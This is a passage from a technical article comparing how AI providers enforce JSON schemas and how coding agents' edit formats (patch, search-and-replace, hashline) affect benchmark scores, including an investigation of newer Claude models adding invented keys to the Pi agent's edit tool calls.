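| Optional keys | No, but a value can be null | Up to 24 | Yes |
| Recursive schemas | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Length of a list | Minimum and maximum | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 | Minimum and maximum |
| Keys that the schema doesn't list | No | No | Yes, if the schema allows them |
| Stated size limits | 5,000 keys, 10 levels, 1,000 enum values | 20 strict tools, 16 fields with alternative types | No numbers, but the API may reject very large or deep schemas |

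A schema written for one company's API may fail with another's. OpenAI requires every key to be present, so a developer marks a field as optional by allowing either a string or null. Anthropic counts each of these fields towards its limit of 16 fields with alternative types, because such types make the compiled grammar grow exponentially. A schema with 20 such fields would work with OpenAI, but Anthropic would reject it until the developer rewrote some of them as keys that can be omitted.

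Anthropic's software libraries work around unsupported schema rules. If a schema says that a number must be at least 100, most of the libraries remove the rule, mention it in the field's description and send the simpler schema. The model can still write 99, because the rule is now only an instruction, like one in a prompt. Some of the libraries then check the finished output against the original schema.

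None of the guarantees covers a refusal or an answer that hits the token limit. OpenAI reports a refusal in a separate field, while Anthropic marks it with a stop reason, and the text may not fit the schema. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of enum values. If the schema lists "Conversation topic 3", the output may contain "Conversation Topic 3" with no error message, though an ordinary validator would reject it.

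Enforcing a schema can also make a model more likely to invent values. OpenAI warns that this can happen when the input is unrelated to the schema. If a required field must hold a date and the text contains none, the model cannot validly leave the field blank unless the schema allows null. Google also tells developers to check the values.

Schema enforcement for tool calls may be off without the developer noticing. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the older Chat Completions interface leaves strict mode off by default. The newer Responses interface tries to convert each tool schema to strict mode, and falls back to unenforced calls if it can't.

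OpenAI also lets developers supply their own grammar for a tool's input, either as a regular expression (a pattern for text) or in a version of Lark, a notation for context-free grammars. A developer could use this for a small command language like the one in ROBOGRID. OpenAI advises keeping grammars simple and rejects those that are too complex. It also warns that a poorly designed grammar can cause a model to produce long, repetitive output that is valid but wrong. Even a working grammar may accept impossible values, as in OpenAI's example for timestamps, which allows any one or two digits as the day and so would accept "February 99th 2025 at 10AM".

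### What has changed since JSONSchemaBench

Geng and colleagues tested six enforcement engines on JSONSchemaBench, a benchmark of real-world schemas they published in January 2025. The best engine supported twice as many schemas as the worst. They measured how many schemas each engine accepted and for how many its output was valid. The compliance rate is the second number divided by the first. An engine that accepts 50 of 100 schemas and produces valid output for 49 has a compliance rate of 98%, while one that accepts 90 and produces valid output for 72 has a rate of only 80%, despite succeeding on far more schemas.

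OpenAI's and Google's engines had the lowest coverage on all but one of the data sets but very high compliance. Geng and colleagues conclude that the two companies chose to support only the features they could enforce reliably. Among the open engines, Guidance had the highest coverage on six of eight data sets. The Guidance project also hosts the benchmark, so its developers had a stake in the result. Outlines scored lower mostly because it timed out. It took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process some common features, such as limits on the length of a list.

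These rankings are now out of date. In November 2025, Google added recursive schemas, alternative types and number ranges, according to its *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025). The comparison didn't include Anthropic, which announced a public beta for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*. The feature now works with all Claude models. OpenAI enforces its custom grammars with the Guidance project's LLGuidance.

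Enforcement is also only one of the things developers have improved. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that GPT-4o with enforcement followed every complex schema in OpenAI's own test, while an older GPT-4 model without it scored below 40%. But OpenAI had also trained its models to understand complicated schemas, so the comparison can't show how much enforcement contributed.

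Users still report problems. Thread titles on OpenAI's developer forum from 2026 mention endless newline characters, schemas that the API used to accept and now rejects, and stray text in foreign scripts inside string values. Titles alone don't show how common these faults are, but the stray text is plausible because a schema that asks for a string usually allows any characters in it.

### Does enforcement lower the quality of answers?

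Researchers have disagreed since at least 2024 about whether enforcing an output format worsens a model's answers. In two studies from that year cited by Singh and colleagues, Tam and colleagues found that requiring JSON, XML or YAML weakened models' reasoning, and Park and colleagues found that simple forms of constrained decoding favour valid outputs with worse content. The free-draft experiment by Reddy and colleagues supports these findings, but Geng and colleagues found that enforcement slightly improved accuracy on reasoning tasks.

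The Structured Output Benchmark also includes a small experiment on newer models, in which Singh and colleagues repeated the test on the 115 meeting records with the schema both included in the prompt and enforced by the developer's API.

| Model | Valid JSON, prompt only | Valid JSON, enforced | Correct values, prompt only | Correct values, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
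| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

Enforcement changed how many outputs were valid but hardly affected the accuracy of the valid ones. That accuracy, again calculated by dividing correct values by valid JSON, went from 27.6% to 28.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 24.6% to 24.4% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and from 20.7% to 21.4% for GPT-5.4.

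Oddly, enforcement didn't bring validity close to 100%. GPT-5.4's drop of about seven records could be chance, but roughly 22 of its 115 enforced outputs still failed. They may have hit the token limit, or the schemas may have broken OpenAI's rules. Singh and colleagues don't explain the failures. Leaving the schema in the prompt may also have hurt the Gemini models' results, since Mintlify's *JSON response*, a copy of a guide to Google's software library, warns that this can lower quality.

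On reasoning tasks, a fixed schema seems to do harm mainly by forcing the model to answer too early. This is less of a risk in extraction, because the answer is already in the text and the model only has to find and copy it.

The order of keys can determine whether a model reasons before it answers. Castillo, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, gave Gemini 100 random schemas and found that every output had its keys in alphabetical order, whatever order the schema used. A key called "answer" would then come before one called "reasoning", so the model would have to answer before reasoning. This kind of reordering may have caused some of the harm that critics attributed to enforcement.

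Since an update in November 2025, Google's API has returned keys in the schema's order for Gemini 2.5 and later models, as OpenAI's does. Anthropic's puts required keys before optional ones. If the answer is required and the explanation is optional, the model writes the answer first, even if the schema lists the explanation first, so the explanation can't inform the answer.

Some engines now let a model alternate between free text and constrained output. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* describes a setting that accepts any text until a chosen marker appears, after which stricter rules can apply. The model can then reason freely before switching to JSON for the result. Models with a separate reasoning phase can do much the same without a special field for reasoning. Anthropic recommends keeping the reasoning in that phase, because a schema that asks for step-by-step thinking may trigger a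 refusal.

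## Editing files in a required patch format

A JSON document can be validated on its own, but an edit must also match the file it changes. Rewriting a whole file to change one line in a thousand is slow and expensive, so most coding agents write only the change, in a notation called an edit format, and the harness applies it. The harness rejects an edit if it can't parse the notation or can't find the place the edit refers to.

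### One change in three formats

Suppose a file called `store.py` contains this function, and the `>` should be `>=`:

```
def is_full(items, limit):
    if len(items) > limit:
        return True
    return False
```

In OpenAI's patch notation, the edit could look like this:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: store.py
@@ def is_full(items, limit):
-    if len(items) > limit:
+    if len(items) >= limit:
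         return True
*** End Patch
```

The `@@` line gives the function to look in. A minus sign marks a line to delete, a plus sign marks a line to add, and a space marks an unchanged line that helps to locate the change. The model has to get all these markers right and copy the deleted and unchanged lines from the file.

OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-4.1 includes a program that applies such patches. The program stops with an error if a marker is missing, if a line starts with any other character, or if the copied lines aren't in the file. If it finds no exact match for the copied lines, it looks for one that ignores spaces at the ends of each line. If the copied lines occur in several places, it changes the first one it reaches, so the patch can alter the wrong code without causing an error.

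Exact search-and-replace, which Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code uses, needs no special notation beyond an ordinary tool call:

```
{
  "path": "store.py",
  "old_string": "if len(items) > limit:",
  "new_string": "if len(items) >= limit:"
}
```

The model must copy the old text character for character, including indentation. The harness rejects the edit if the old text isn't in the file or occurs more than once.

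The third format, hashline, adds a line number and a short tag to every line when the agent reads the file:

```
1:a3|def is_full(items, limit):
2:f1|    if len(items) > limit:
3:0e|        return True
4:b7|    return False
```

The agent then asks the harness to replace line `2:f1` with a new line. It copies only the line number and the tag, not the old code, but it must write the whole new line with its indentation. The tag is a hash, a short code that the harness computes from the line's content. If the line has changed since the agent read it, the tags normally differ and the harness rejects the edit. *Hashline Edit Format*, a post by developers who built their own version, describes tags with 256 possible values, so a changed line would have about a 1 in 256 chance of keeping its old tag.

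### Bölük's experiment

Can Bölük, a security researcher who maintains the open-source coding agent oh-my-pi, compared the three formats in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (February 2026). He took files from React, a widely used JavaScript library, and planted a small bug in each, for example by swapping an operator, changing true to false or removing an early return. The model received tools to read, edit and write files, and a plain-English description that identified the function and the kind of bug. It succeeded if the repaired file matched the original, either directly or after automatic formatting.

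In one test, 16 models attempted 180 tasks three times each. The patch format was the worst for nearly every model, and the hashline format matched or beat search-and-replace for most. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time, and GLM-4.7's failed 46.2% of the time.

These failure rates are for single edits, and an agent can retry a failed edit. If each of Grok 4's patches failed independently, three in a row would fail only 13% of the time (0.507³). Most of a model's tasks would therefore fail only if its failure rate were much higher or its failures tended to repeat. That seems to have happened with Grok Code Fast 1, which completed 6.7% of the tasks with patches and 68.3% of the same tasks with hashline.

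MiniMax's pass rate rose by a factor of 2.1, according to the oh-my-pi project page. Grok 4 Fast wrote 61% fewer output tokens, which Bölük attributes to fewer retries. Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3% with hashline, 5.0 percentage points more than with search-and-replace.

The gains for Grok Code Fast 1 and Gemini 3 Flash are not directly comparable. Grok Code Fast 1 gained 62 points over the patch format, and would presumably have gained much of that from search-and-replace too. Gemini gained 5 points over a format that already worked for it, which is close to what chance could produce. The scores of 6.7%, 68.3% and 78.3% and the 5.0-point lead are all multiples of 1/60, an unlikely coincidence with 540 attempts per model and format. If the scores are based on 60 tasks, Gemini's lead is three tasks.

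### OpenAI's training on its own format

Grok and GLM had to follow a patch format that another company invented, while OpenAI's models had been trained on it. OpenAI told developers in its GPT-4.1 guide that it had "extensively trained" the model on this format and had used the published patch program in the training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) describes the later model as post-trained on specific coding tools, including the one for patches. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* strongly recommends the company's exact patch tool, again because of training, and warns that tools outside the recommended set can need more tuning.

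The training also helped with formats other than OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives scores on programming exercises from Aider, an open-source coding agent. Models either rewrote the whole file or wrote search-and-replace blocks.

| Model | Whole file | Search-and-replace blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.7% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.7% | 31.6% |
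| o1 | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| o3-mini | 66.7% | 60.4% |

GPT-4o's score fell by two-fifths when it had to write edits instead of whole files. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had specifically trained to follow such formats, scored no lower with edits. These models are old, but the comparison separates skill at solving exercises from skill at writing the solutions as edits. GPT-4o could evidently solve many exercises that it couldn't express as edits.

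OpenAI's current guide, *Apply Patch*, uses GPT-6 Astra in its examples and tells developers not to supply a schema for the patch tool, because the model can already build the operations. The prompt may also help. In *Responses API Patches function*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer printed what appears to be the hidden description that the API adds to the prompt. It explains the notation, includes a complete grammar and instructs the model to follow it. OpenAI's models therefore have both the training and a careful prompt, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributes.

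How the patch is encoded also matters. In the GPT-4.1 version, the patch was inside a JSON string, so the model had to escape every line break and quotation mark. GPT-5.1's built-in tool takes the patch as plain text, and OpenAI reports that this tool reduced patch failures by 35%. OpenAI gives no starting rate, so failures could have fallen from 20% to 13% or from 2% to 1.3%.

OpenAI's 2025 advice also conflicted with hashline's design. Its GPT-4.1 guide lists two other formats that worked well and notes that both avoid line numbers and repeat the exact code to be replaced. Hashline uses line numbers and repeats no code. It probably works anyway because it prints each number beside its line, so the model can copy the number instead of counting.

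### Could constrained decoding explain the gap?

Bölük suspects that OpenAI also uses constrained decoding when its Codex models write a patch. If so, models from other companies would have to write the format without that help, and even OpenAI's own models could do worse in a third-party harness than in Codex, the company's coding agent.

There is good evidence for this. *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* shows developers how to attach a grammar to the patch tool, and OpenAI enforces such grammars during generation. *Agent IDE* (2025), a public copy of Codex's source code, records a bug in an early version of the grammar. The rule for an added line was:

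```
add_line: "+" /(.+)/ LF
```

The `.+` matches at least one character, so the grammar did not allow a patch to add an empty line. A programmer at OpenAI changed it to `.*`, which also matches zero characters, and confirmed that the model then produced empty lines. The simpler explanation is that a mask had blocked them before, though the model might have avoided them only because the prompt contained the same rule.

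Such a grammar can prevent only some failures. It guarantees the opening and closing markers and a plus, minus or space at the start of each line of a change. It accepts any text after that character, because a fixed grammar can't contain the lines of a file the agent hasn't opened yet. A patch that misquotes the file therefore satisfies the grammar but fails when the harness tries to apply it. The failure rates for Grok 4 and GLM-4.7 combine formatting errors with misquotes, so they don't show how many failures a grammar would have prevented.

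OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, now offers the patch format as a tool for models generally and validates the syntax of each patch. The customer's software detects lines misquoted from the file only when it applies the patch.

### Objections to the experiment

Bölük invented hashline, the winning format, and his project advertises it with these results. In a Hacker News discussion, *Improving 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon. Only the Harness Changed*, one commenter called the technique very cool but oversold, since the improvement was about 5% on a find-and-replace test that Bölük designed himself. That criticism is fair for the comparison between hashline and search-and-replace. It doesn't apply to the larger finding that many models fail with OpenAI's patch format, and Bölük had less of a stake in that result.

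The tasks are also mechanical, since the prompt includes the bug's location and a rough description of it, and nearly all the remaining difficulty is in making the edit. This is a sensible way to compare formats, but it exaggerates how much a better format would help in ordinary work, where a model often makes the wrong change. Real tasks can need many edits, though, so even a low failure rate per edit can matter.

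The scoring rule is strict too, since a correct fix that differs from the original code counts as a failure. But it is equally strict for all three formats.

### A second test with a different result

In *Hashline vs Replace*, the developer nwyin repeated part of the comparison with a new test, edit-bench, which also plants small bugs in existing code. It has 20 tasks in each of three programming languages, and each model had one attempt per task. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

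| Model | Python, replace | Python, hashline | TypeScript, replace | TypeScript, hashline | Rust, replace | Rust, hashline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 70% | 80% | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65% | 50% | 75% | 70% | 45% | 55% |

Across all 180 pairs of model and task, the models solved 143 with search-and-replace and 136 with hashline, a difference well within the noise. The formats tied on TypeScript, and hashline was two tasks ahead on Rust. Only Python shows a sizeable gap, with 50 tasks solved using search-and-replace and 41 using hashline. With 60 attempts per format, even that gap could just about be chance.

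If the Python gap is real, indentation may explain it, as nwyin suggests. A hashline edit replaces whole lines, so the model has to rewrite the leading spaces, and in Python a wrong number of spaces changes or breaks the program. The search-and-replace edit to `store.py` didn't touch the leading spaces. Bölük's test could hardly detect this weakness, because JavaScript ignores indentation and he compared the code after formatting, which would have corrected most indentation errors.

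The two tests' results agree more closely than their conclusions. Gemini 3 Flash, the only model with figures from both, gained 5 points from hashline in Bölük's JavaScript test and 5 points in nwyin's TypeScript test, though the second gain is a single task. TypeScript is JavaScript with types, so that test is the closest match to Bölük's. nwyin also points out that Bölük's harness used a language server, which reports type errors, and that this feedback could interact with the edit format.

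nwyin concludes that the edit format is not the bottleneck for current models, because the gap between Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini was much larger than the gap between formats. But the test left out the patch format and the models that had the most trouble with it. It supports the narrower claim that a capable model does about equally well with search-and-replace and hashline.

Bölük blames search-and-replace failures on the need to reproduce every space, but nwyin examined 20 failed edits and found only one with a stray space at the end of a line. A fallback that ignored differences in spacing was never triggered. In about 11 of the failed edits, the model had invented the text to be replaced, and in about eight it had copied line numbers into that text. nwyin calls the copied line numbers a model bug, but a harness that removed them would probably fix the problem.

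### Evidence from other tests

Bölük cites earlier results that fit his own. In Aider's tests, changing the format raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 26% to 59%, while the older GPT-3.5 scored only 19% with the same format because it couldn't reliably write valid edits. Diff-XYZ, a benchmark from the software company JetBrains, found no format that was best for all models and uses.

He also cites *EDIT-Bench*, by Chi and colleagues, which is unrelated to nwyin's test. Its final version reports that only 3 of 40 models solved more than 60% of 545 problems drawn from real use. This is weaker support, because the problems test whether a model understands the change a programmer wants, so a low score could have little to do with notation.

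Another approach is to edit a program's syntax tree, the nested structure that a parser builds from the code. In oh-my-pi's tool for this, the model writes a pattern such as `console.log($X)`, where `$X` stands for anything, and the tool shows how many places match before it changes them. This avoids copying each line, but the model has to write a correct pattern. Bölük's experiment compared only the three text formats, so it did not test this approach.

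A comparison of complete harnesses found much smaller effects. The Belgian research institute imec ran two models in three harnesses without customisation, and its *Does your harness* reports that all combinations solved between 44% and 53% of the tasks. Changing the harness made a difference of only two or three tasks. This is compatible with Bölük's results if each harness had an edit tool that both models could use, because a format that suits a model badly can greatly lower the model's score, but improving a format that already works adds little.

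### What a coding score measures

A simple model makes the problem clearer. Let *f* be the share of tasks for which a model finds the right change, and *g* the share of those changes that it gets into the file in the required format, retries included. Then

score = *f* × *g*

Grok Code Fast 1 scored 68.3% with hashline, so its *f* is at least that high. If *f* doesn't depend on the format, *g* for the patch format was at most 6.7/68.3, or about 10%. A benchmark that allowed only patches would have ranked it among models that can hardly program, although it could find the right fix for at least two-thirds of these bugs.

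A benchmark that requires one edit format gives an advantage to any developer that trained for that format, even though it treats every model identically. A test that requires OpenAI's patch format favours OpenAI, and one that requires search-and-replace probably favours Anthropic, whose own agent uses it.

Benchmark organisers differ in whether they adapt the test setup to each model. In February 2026, the software developer Simon Willison noted that the SWE-bench leaderboard, which tests models on real bug reports, used the same system prompt for every model. Willison (2026) later asked, in *4th July 2026*, whether independent harnesses such as Pi should include several edit tools and choose one to suit the model. The research organisation Epoch AI does something similar in its own runs, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*, by giving newer OpenAI models their native patch and shell tools.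 Its scores come closer to each model's best performance, but the test is no longer quite the same for every model.

Even small differences between harnesses can change how the top models rank. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) compares two reports of scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Claude Mythos 5 scored 84.3% in OpenAI's report and 88.0% in Anthropic's harness. OpenAI reported 88.0% for its own GPT-5.5, so Mythos 5 was either almost four points behind or level, depending on which score is used. The two reports also differed by 3.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.9 points for Claude Fable 5. The edit format is only one of many possible causes of these gaps.

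*Entries for August 24, 2026* (2026) proposes running each benchmark in at least two harnesses. Its author accepts that developers train models for a particular harness and that a fair test has to include it, but objects that companies selling closed models benefit when people treat the two as inseparable. Using two harnesses would at least expose cases like Grok Code Fast 1, where one score is ten times the other. For a developer whose software supports only one edit format, though, the score in that format is the relevant one, even if it understates how well the model can program.

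## Newer Claude models and the Pi edit tool

Training a model on one edit tool may make it worse at using others, including tools that its predecessors handled well. The evidence is a bug in Pi, a small open-source coding agent. In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, Zechner (2025) says he wrote Pi because established agents had accumulated too many unneeded features. In July 2026, Ronacher, who also works on Pi, investigated a report about its edit tool.

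Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes put made-up keys in their calls to Pi's edit tool. Pi rejected these calls, and the model had to try again. Ronacher did not see the problem in any older Claude model. He also tried all of OpenAI's Codex models except GPT-5.6, which he couldn't yet access, and did not see the problem in those either.

### A valid call and a rejected one

Pi's edit tool uses search-and-replace, but one call can make several replacements, so the old and new text go inside a list. The change to `store.py` from the previous section would look like this:

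```
{
  "path": "store.py",
  "edits": [
    {
      "oldText": "if len(items) > limit:",
      "newText": "if len(items) >= limit:"
    }
  ]
}
```

With one of the keys that Ronacher found, the same call fails:

```
{
  "path": "store.py",
  "edits": [
    {
      "oldText": "if len(items) > limit:",
      "newText": "if len(items) >= limit:",
      "requireUnique": true
    }
  ]
}
```

Both calls are valid JSON and specify the same change. Pi's schema allows only `oldText` and `newText` in each replacement, so the extra line makes the second call invalid. In the failed calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the last byte, and the nonsense came after them.

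The keys varied from one attempt to the next. Some, such as `matchCase` and `forceMatchCount`, look like search tool options. Others, such as `oldText2` and `newText2`, look like the start of a second replacement, though both are empty in the example Ronacher prints. `cost` and `children` have no obvious purpose, and one call contained `event.0.additionalProperties`, which seems to include a JSON Schema keyword.

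Deleting the unknown keys would repair most of these calls, but it would be riskier with a key like `forceMatchCount`, which may be meant to limit how many places the edit changes.

### When the calls failed

A simple request in a new conversation never triggered the error. It appeared when the model had already read files, worked out a problem and then written an edit of several lines. Even then, only some sessions triggered it, and Ronacher could reproduce it only with transcripts from another user, Petr Baudis. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 were:

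| Condition | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| New conversation with a single request | none |
| Continuing Baudis's session | about 20% |
| The same, with earlier reasoning removed | about half as high |
| Strict mode switched on | none |

Ronacher doesn't give the number of runs, so the precision of these rates is unknown. The strict-mode result needs little statistical support, because strict mode is designed to block undeclared keys. Even without that, thirty runs without a failure would be enough to show that the failure rate had fallen, since a true rate of 20% would produce that result only about 0.1% of the time (0.8³⁰).

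The effect of removing the reasoning is less certain. A drop from 20% to 10% would clearly exceed sampling error only with about 100 runs of each kind. More runs also wouldn't show how common the problem was among Pi's users, because the 20% comes from a session chosen for producing the error.

### Ronacher's explanation

Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained its newer models in Claude Code or something very similar. He bases this on what he saw in Claude Code's program and on guesses about training.

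| Step in the argument | Basis |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's edit tool takes one old string, one new string and an optional `replace_all` flag, without a list | Observed in the program |
| Claude Code silently deletes unknown keys and accepts some alternative names for known ones | Observed in the program |
| Anthropic trained the newer models in this harness or a similar one | Conjecture |
| Training therefore did little to discourage extra keys | Conjecture |
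| The models learned to expect one more optional key in an edit | Conjecture |
| In Pi they have no learned name for that key, so they make one up each time | Conjecture |

Claude Code is closed-source, but Ronacher could read a compressed version of the program that runs on users' computers. Besides deleting unknown keys, Claude Code converts values of the wrong type, repairs broken Unicode characters and retries tool calls that the model has leaked into its visible text. It also accepts `path` in place of the schema's `file_path`, and `old_str` in place of `old_string`. Ronacher thinks `old_str` may come from an older, documented text-editing tool on which Anthropic trained earlier models.

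Whether training discourages extra keys depends on what reinforcement learning rewards. Suppose two attempts make the same correct edit, but one call also contains `"notes": ""`. If the harness deletes that key, both attempts complete the task and earn the same reward, so the reward does not discourage the key.

A stricter harness might not discourage bad calls much either. Pi also lets the model try again, and the second call usually works. If the reward depends only on the final state of the files, a rejected call doesn't lower it unless the model runs out of turns. Rejecting bad calls would therefore discourage them strongly only if training also penalised wasted turns, or if failures often repeated. Ronacher's argument assumes that rejected calls would have lowered the reward, and outsiders don't know whether that is true of Anthropic's training.

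A missing penalty also can't explain why the newer models add the keys. Ronacher explains this by the optional `replace_all` flag in Claude Code's edit tool. A model that has written thousands of edits for that tool has often put another key after the new text. Pi's tool has a similar purpose but different key names, so the model may add a key with a plausible made-up name.

This would explain the variety of names, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If habits from Claude Code were the cause, we might expect to see `replace_all` itself, or `old_string` in place of `oldText`, but Ronacher lists neither among the stray keys. Keys such as `oldText2` also look more like an attempt to add another replacement than a misplaced option.

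### One token decides

The stray keys appear after the closing quotation mark of `newText`, where the model has to write either a closing brace or a comma. If it writes a comma, it has to add another key, but it has already used both keys that the schema allows. One wrong token is therefore enough to invalidate a call whose content is correct.

Several replacements in one call give the model several chances to make this mistake. If it wrongly adds a key with probability *q* after each of *m* replacements, and these mistakes are independent, then

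failure rate = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

A 20% failure rate means *q* = 20% if each call contains one replacement, but only 5.4% if each contains four. The failures may therefore have come from a fairly small chance of error repeated with each replacement in a call. Ronacher doesn't report how many replacements the failed calls contained, but counting them would be an easy way to check this.

The calculation also suggests that strict mode does little harm here. If the model has put 20% of its probability on the comma, the feasible mass is 0.8 and the distortion, measured as in the first section, is ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22. The model has already written the old and new text by this point, so the mask can't affect them. Ronacher used to be more sceptical of constrained decoding because it can lower quality, but this bug changed his mind considerably.

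### Other possible causes

The simplest alternative explanation is the length of the conversation. Fresh requests never failed, and removing old reasoning shortened the conversation and lowered the failure rate. But length can't easily explain why the older Claude models did not fail, unless they handle long conversations better than the newer ones. Ronacher doesn't report a test that replaced the reasoning with unrelated text of the same length, which would separate the effect of length from that of content.

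The model may also have copied mistakes from the conversation. Baudis's session came from someone who had run into the bug, so it may already have contained rejected calls. Pi's later release notes, for version 1.3.0, describe a related problem. When a user switched models, Pi used to show the new model the previous model's reasoning as ordinary text, and the new model could then start writing its own reasoning into its visible answers. Copying could explain why fresh requests never failed, but not where the first stray key came from.

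Ronacher's theory can also explain the effect of context, though only after the fact. A session with file reading, reasoning and edits probably resembles training in Claude Code more closely than a single request does, so it could bring out the learned habit more strongly.

Having to escape code in JSON may contribute to the error. Leaked markers suggest that Claude writes string arguments as plain text but lists as JSON. Pi's tool takes a list of edits, so the model would have to escape the new code, as GPT-4.1 did with its patches. Claude Code's tool has no list, so the model could write the same code directly. The model may be more likely to get the schema's keys wrong after several hundred tokens of escaped code.

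But escaping usually causes a different kind of error. In *fix*, a change to Docker's coding agent, trungutt (2026) found broken JSON in 11 of 53 edit calls (21%). Most of the broken calls had a single extra bracket in the wrong place, which trungutt attributes to the brackets and escape characters in the edited text. The rate is close to Ronacher's, but Pi's failed calls parsed correctly and contained the right code. If escaping alone had confused Claude, damaged strings or brackets would be more likely than a well-formed `"requireUnique": true`.

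Changes on the server are harder to rule out. The same model can produce different tool calls depending on which company serves it. In *Deterministic `editToolCall` JSON parse failure on `cursor-agent`*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that every edit by Claude Opus 4.7 failed on Amazon's Bedrock service, always because of a missing comma at the same position, while identical calls through Google's Vertex service all succeeded. Anthropic also warns in *Troubleshooting tool use* that newer models escape Unicode characters and forward slashes in tool arguments differently than older ones.

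A fault in the server's processing could drop a comma, but it is unlikely to produce dozens of different key names. The server could still affect how often these names appear. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic enforces some basic JSON syntax even without strict mode. That would keep brackets and commas correct but allow any key name, which fits the failed calls. If Anthropic enforced more than this for its older models, the newer ones could look worse even if they were no more likely to generate wrong keys. There is no direct evidence that it did.

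The good results of OpenAI's models are also hard to interpret. OpenAI trained them heavily on its own patch format, yet they used Pi's very different tool without trouble, so specialised training on one tool is not enough to cause this error. But OpenAI's newer API tries to enforce each tool's schema by default, so the Codex models may have benefited from enforcement that the Claude models lacked. Ronacher doesn't say whether they did.

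Pi's tool had also changed. Pi's *Changelog* records that on 29 March 2026 the `edits` list became the only way to specify replacements. Ronacher recalls that Claude Opus 4.5 adapted exceptionally well to unfamiliar edit tools when it launched in late 2025, but any of that experience in Pi was with an earlier version of the tool. His statement that older models don't show the error is better evidence of a regression than his memory of the launch, though it would be stronger if he gave the number of runs for each model.

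A change in training still seems the most likely reason that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 differ from older Claude models. The evidence that a forgiving harness caused the difference is much weaker. Outsiders could test the harness explanation by training two copies of an open model on the same tasks, one in a harness that deletes unknown keys and one in a harness that rejects them.

### How Pi dealt with the problem

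Pi's first repair made it more like Claude Code. Ronacher's investigation began with issue 6278 on Pi's tracker. As a result, according to Pi's release notes, the edit tool now allows "model-invented extra replacement fields" instead of rejecting otherwise valid edits. This stopped the wasted attempts but also hid the mistakes. If Ronacher is right about training, any developer who later trained a model in Pi would risk teaching it the same habit of inventing fields.

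Pi then moved towards strict mode, adding experimental schema enforcement in version 0.84.2 for the tools that read, write and edit files and run commands. The same release began accepting a single replacement that a model had written without the surrounding list. Version 0.86.0 turned enforcement on by default for these tools, in a setting called "strict-prefer". The name suggests that Pi enforces schemas only where it can.

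The two repairs conflict for Claude models. Anthropic doesn't accept strict schemas that allow undeclared keys, so Pi can use strict mode only if it sends a tighter schema than the one it adopted after issue 6278.

Ronacher presumes that Claude Code doesn't use strict mode itself because of Anthropic's limits on complicated schemas. These limits apply to all strict tools in a request combined, so a harness with many tools can exceed them even if each schema is simple. Each optional key roughly doubles part of the grammar, because the key may be present or absent, and the server gives up if compiling the grammar takes more than 180 seconds. Anthropic advises developers with too many tools to use strict mode only for those where a bad call would do real damage. Pi has only a handful of built-in tools, so it can more easily use strict mode for all of them.

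### Anthropic's documentation and later models

Anthropic's troubleshooting guide has an entry for tool arguments that don't exist in the schema. It gives the likely cause as "model over-generation without strict mode" and recommends switching strict mode on. The entry describes the symptom Ronacher saw, but it doesn't mention Pi, name the affected models, give a failure rate or explain why some models would do this more than others.

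Anthropic's *Strict tool use* guarantees correct argument names and types for all its models, and uses Claude Opus 5.5 in its examples. It says that without enforcement, a booking tool could, for example, receive the word "two" where it needs the number 2. Anthropic therefore treats such errors as a general risk of unenforced calls, not as a fault in particular model versions.

The behaviour of later Claude models is harder to judge. Ronacher left out Claude Fable because he wasn't sure whether Anthropic's safety classifiers would silently pass his requests to Opus. Pi had already made enforcement the default when it added Claude Opus 5.5 in version 0.87.1, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. If these models still tend to add keys, strict mode will normally hide this from Pi's users. A fair retest would switch enforcement off, continue Baudis's session many times with each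 model, and count stray keys before Pi accepts or removes them.

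## Unfamiliar tools and rewritten tool schemas

The rejected calls in Pi came from one edit tool and one troublesome session. Two larger experiments from 2026 tested how models handle unfamiliar tools. One counted models' errors in puzzles full of such tools, and the other rewrote the tool schemas while keeping the tasks the same.

### Puzzles with new tools

*AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 270 escape-room puzzles in which one tool's output is an input to another. The tools do ordinary things, such as converting numbers or unpacking archives, but the model has to work out from a story how they fit together. In one puzzle, the model cleans up a password, opens an archive with it, finds the shortest path in the graph inside, and uses the path's length in further calculations. The last tool's output is the answer.

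A puzzle's difficulty is the number of tools and items in it, from 5 to 25. The model can inspect a tool to see its arguments, or call it. If a call fails, the environment returns an error message explaining the problem, and the model can try the call again. Each model had one attempt per puzzle through an official API, so differences between hosts should not affect the results.

The table covers the 60 puzzles of difficulty 20. A missing-argument error is a call that leaves out a required argument. The rate in the last column is the number of errors per puzzle divided by the number of calls per puzzle.

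| Model | Puzzles solved | Calls per puzzle | Missing arguments per puzzle | Missing arguments per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
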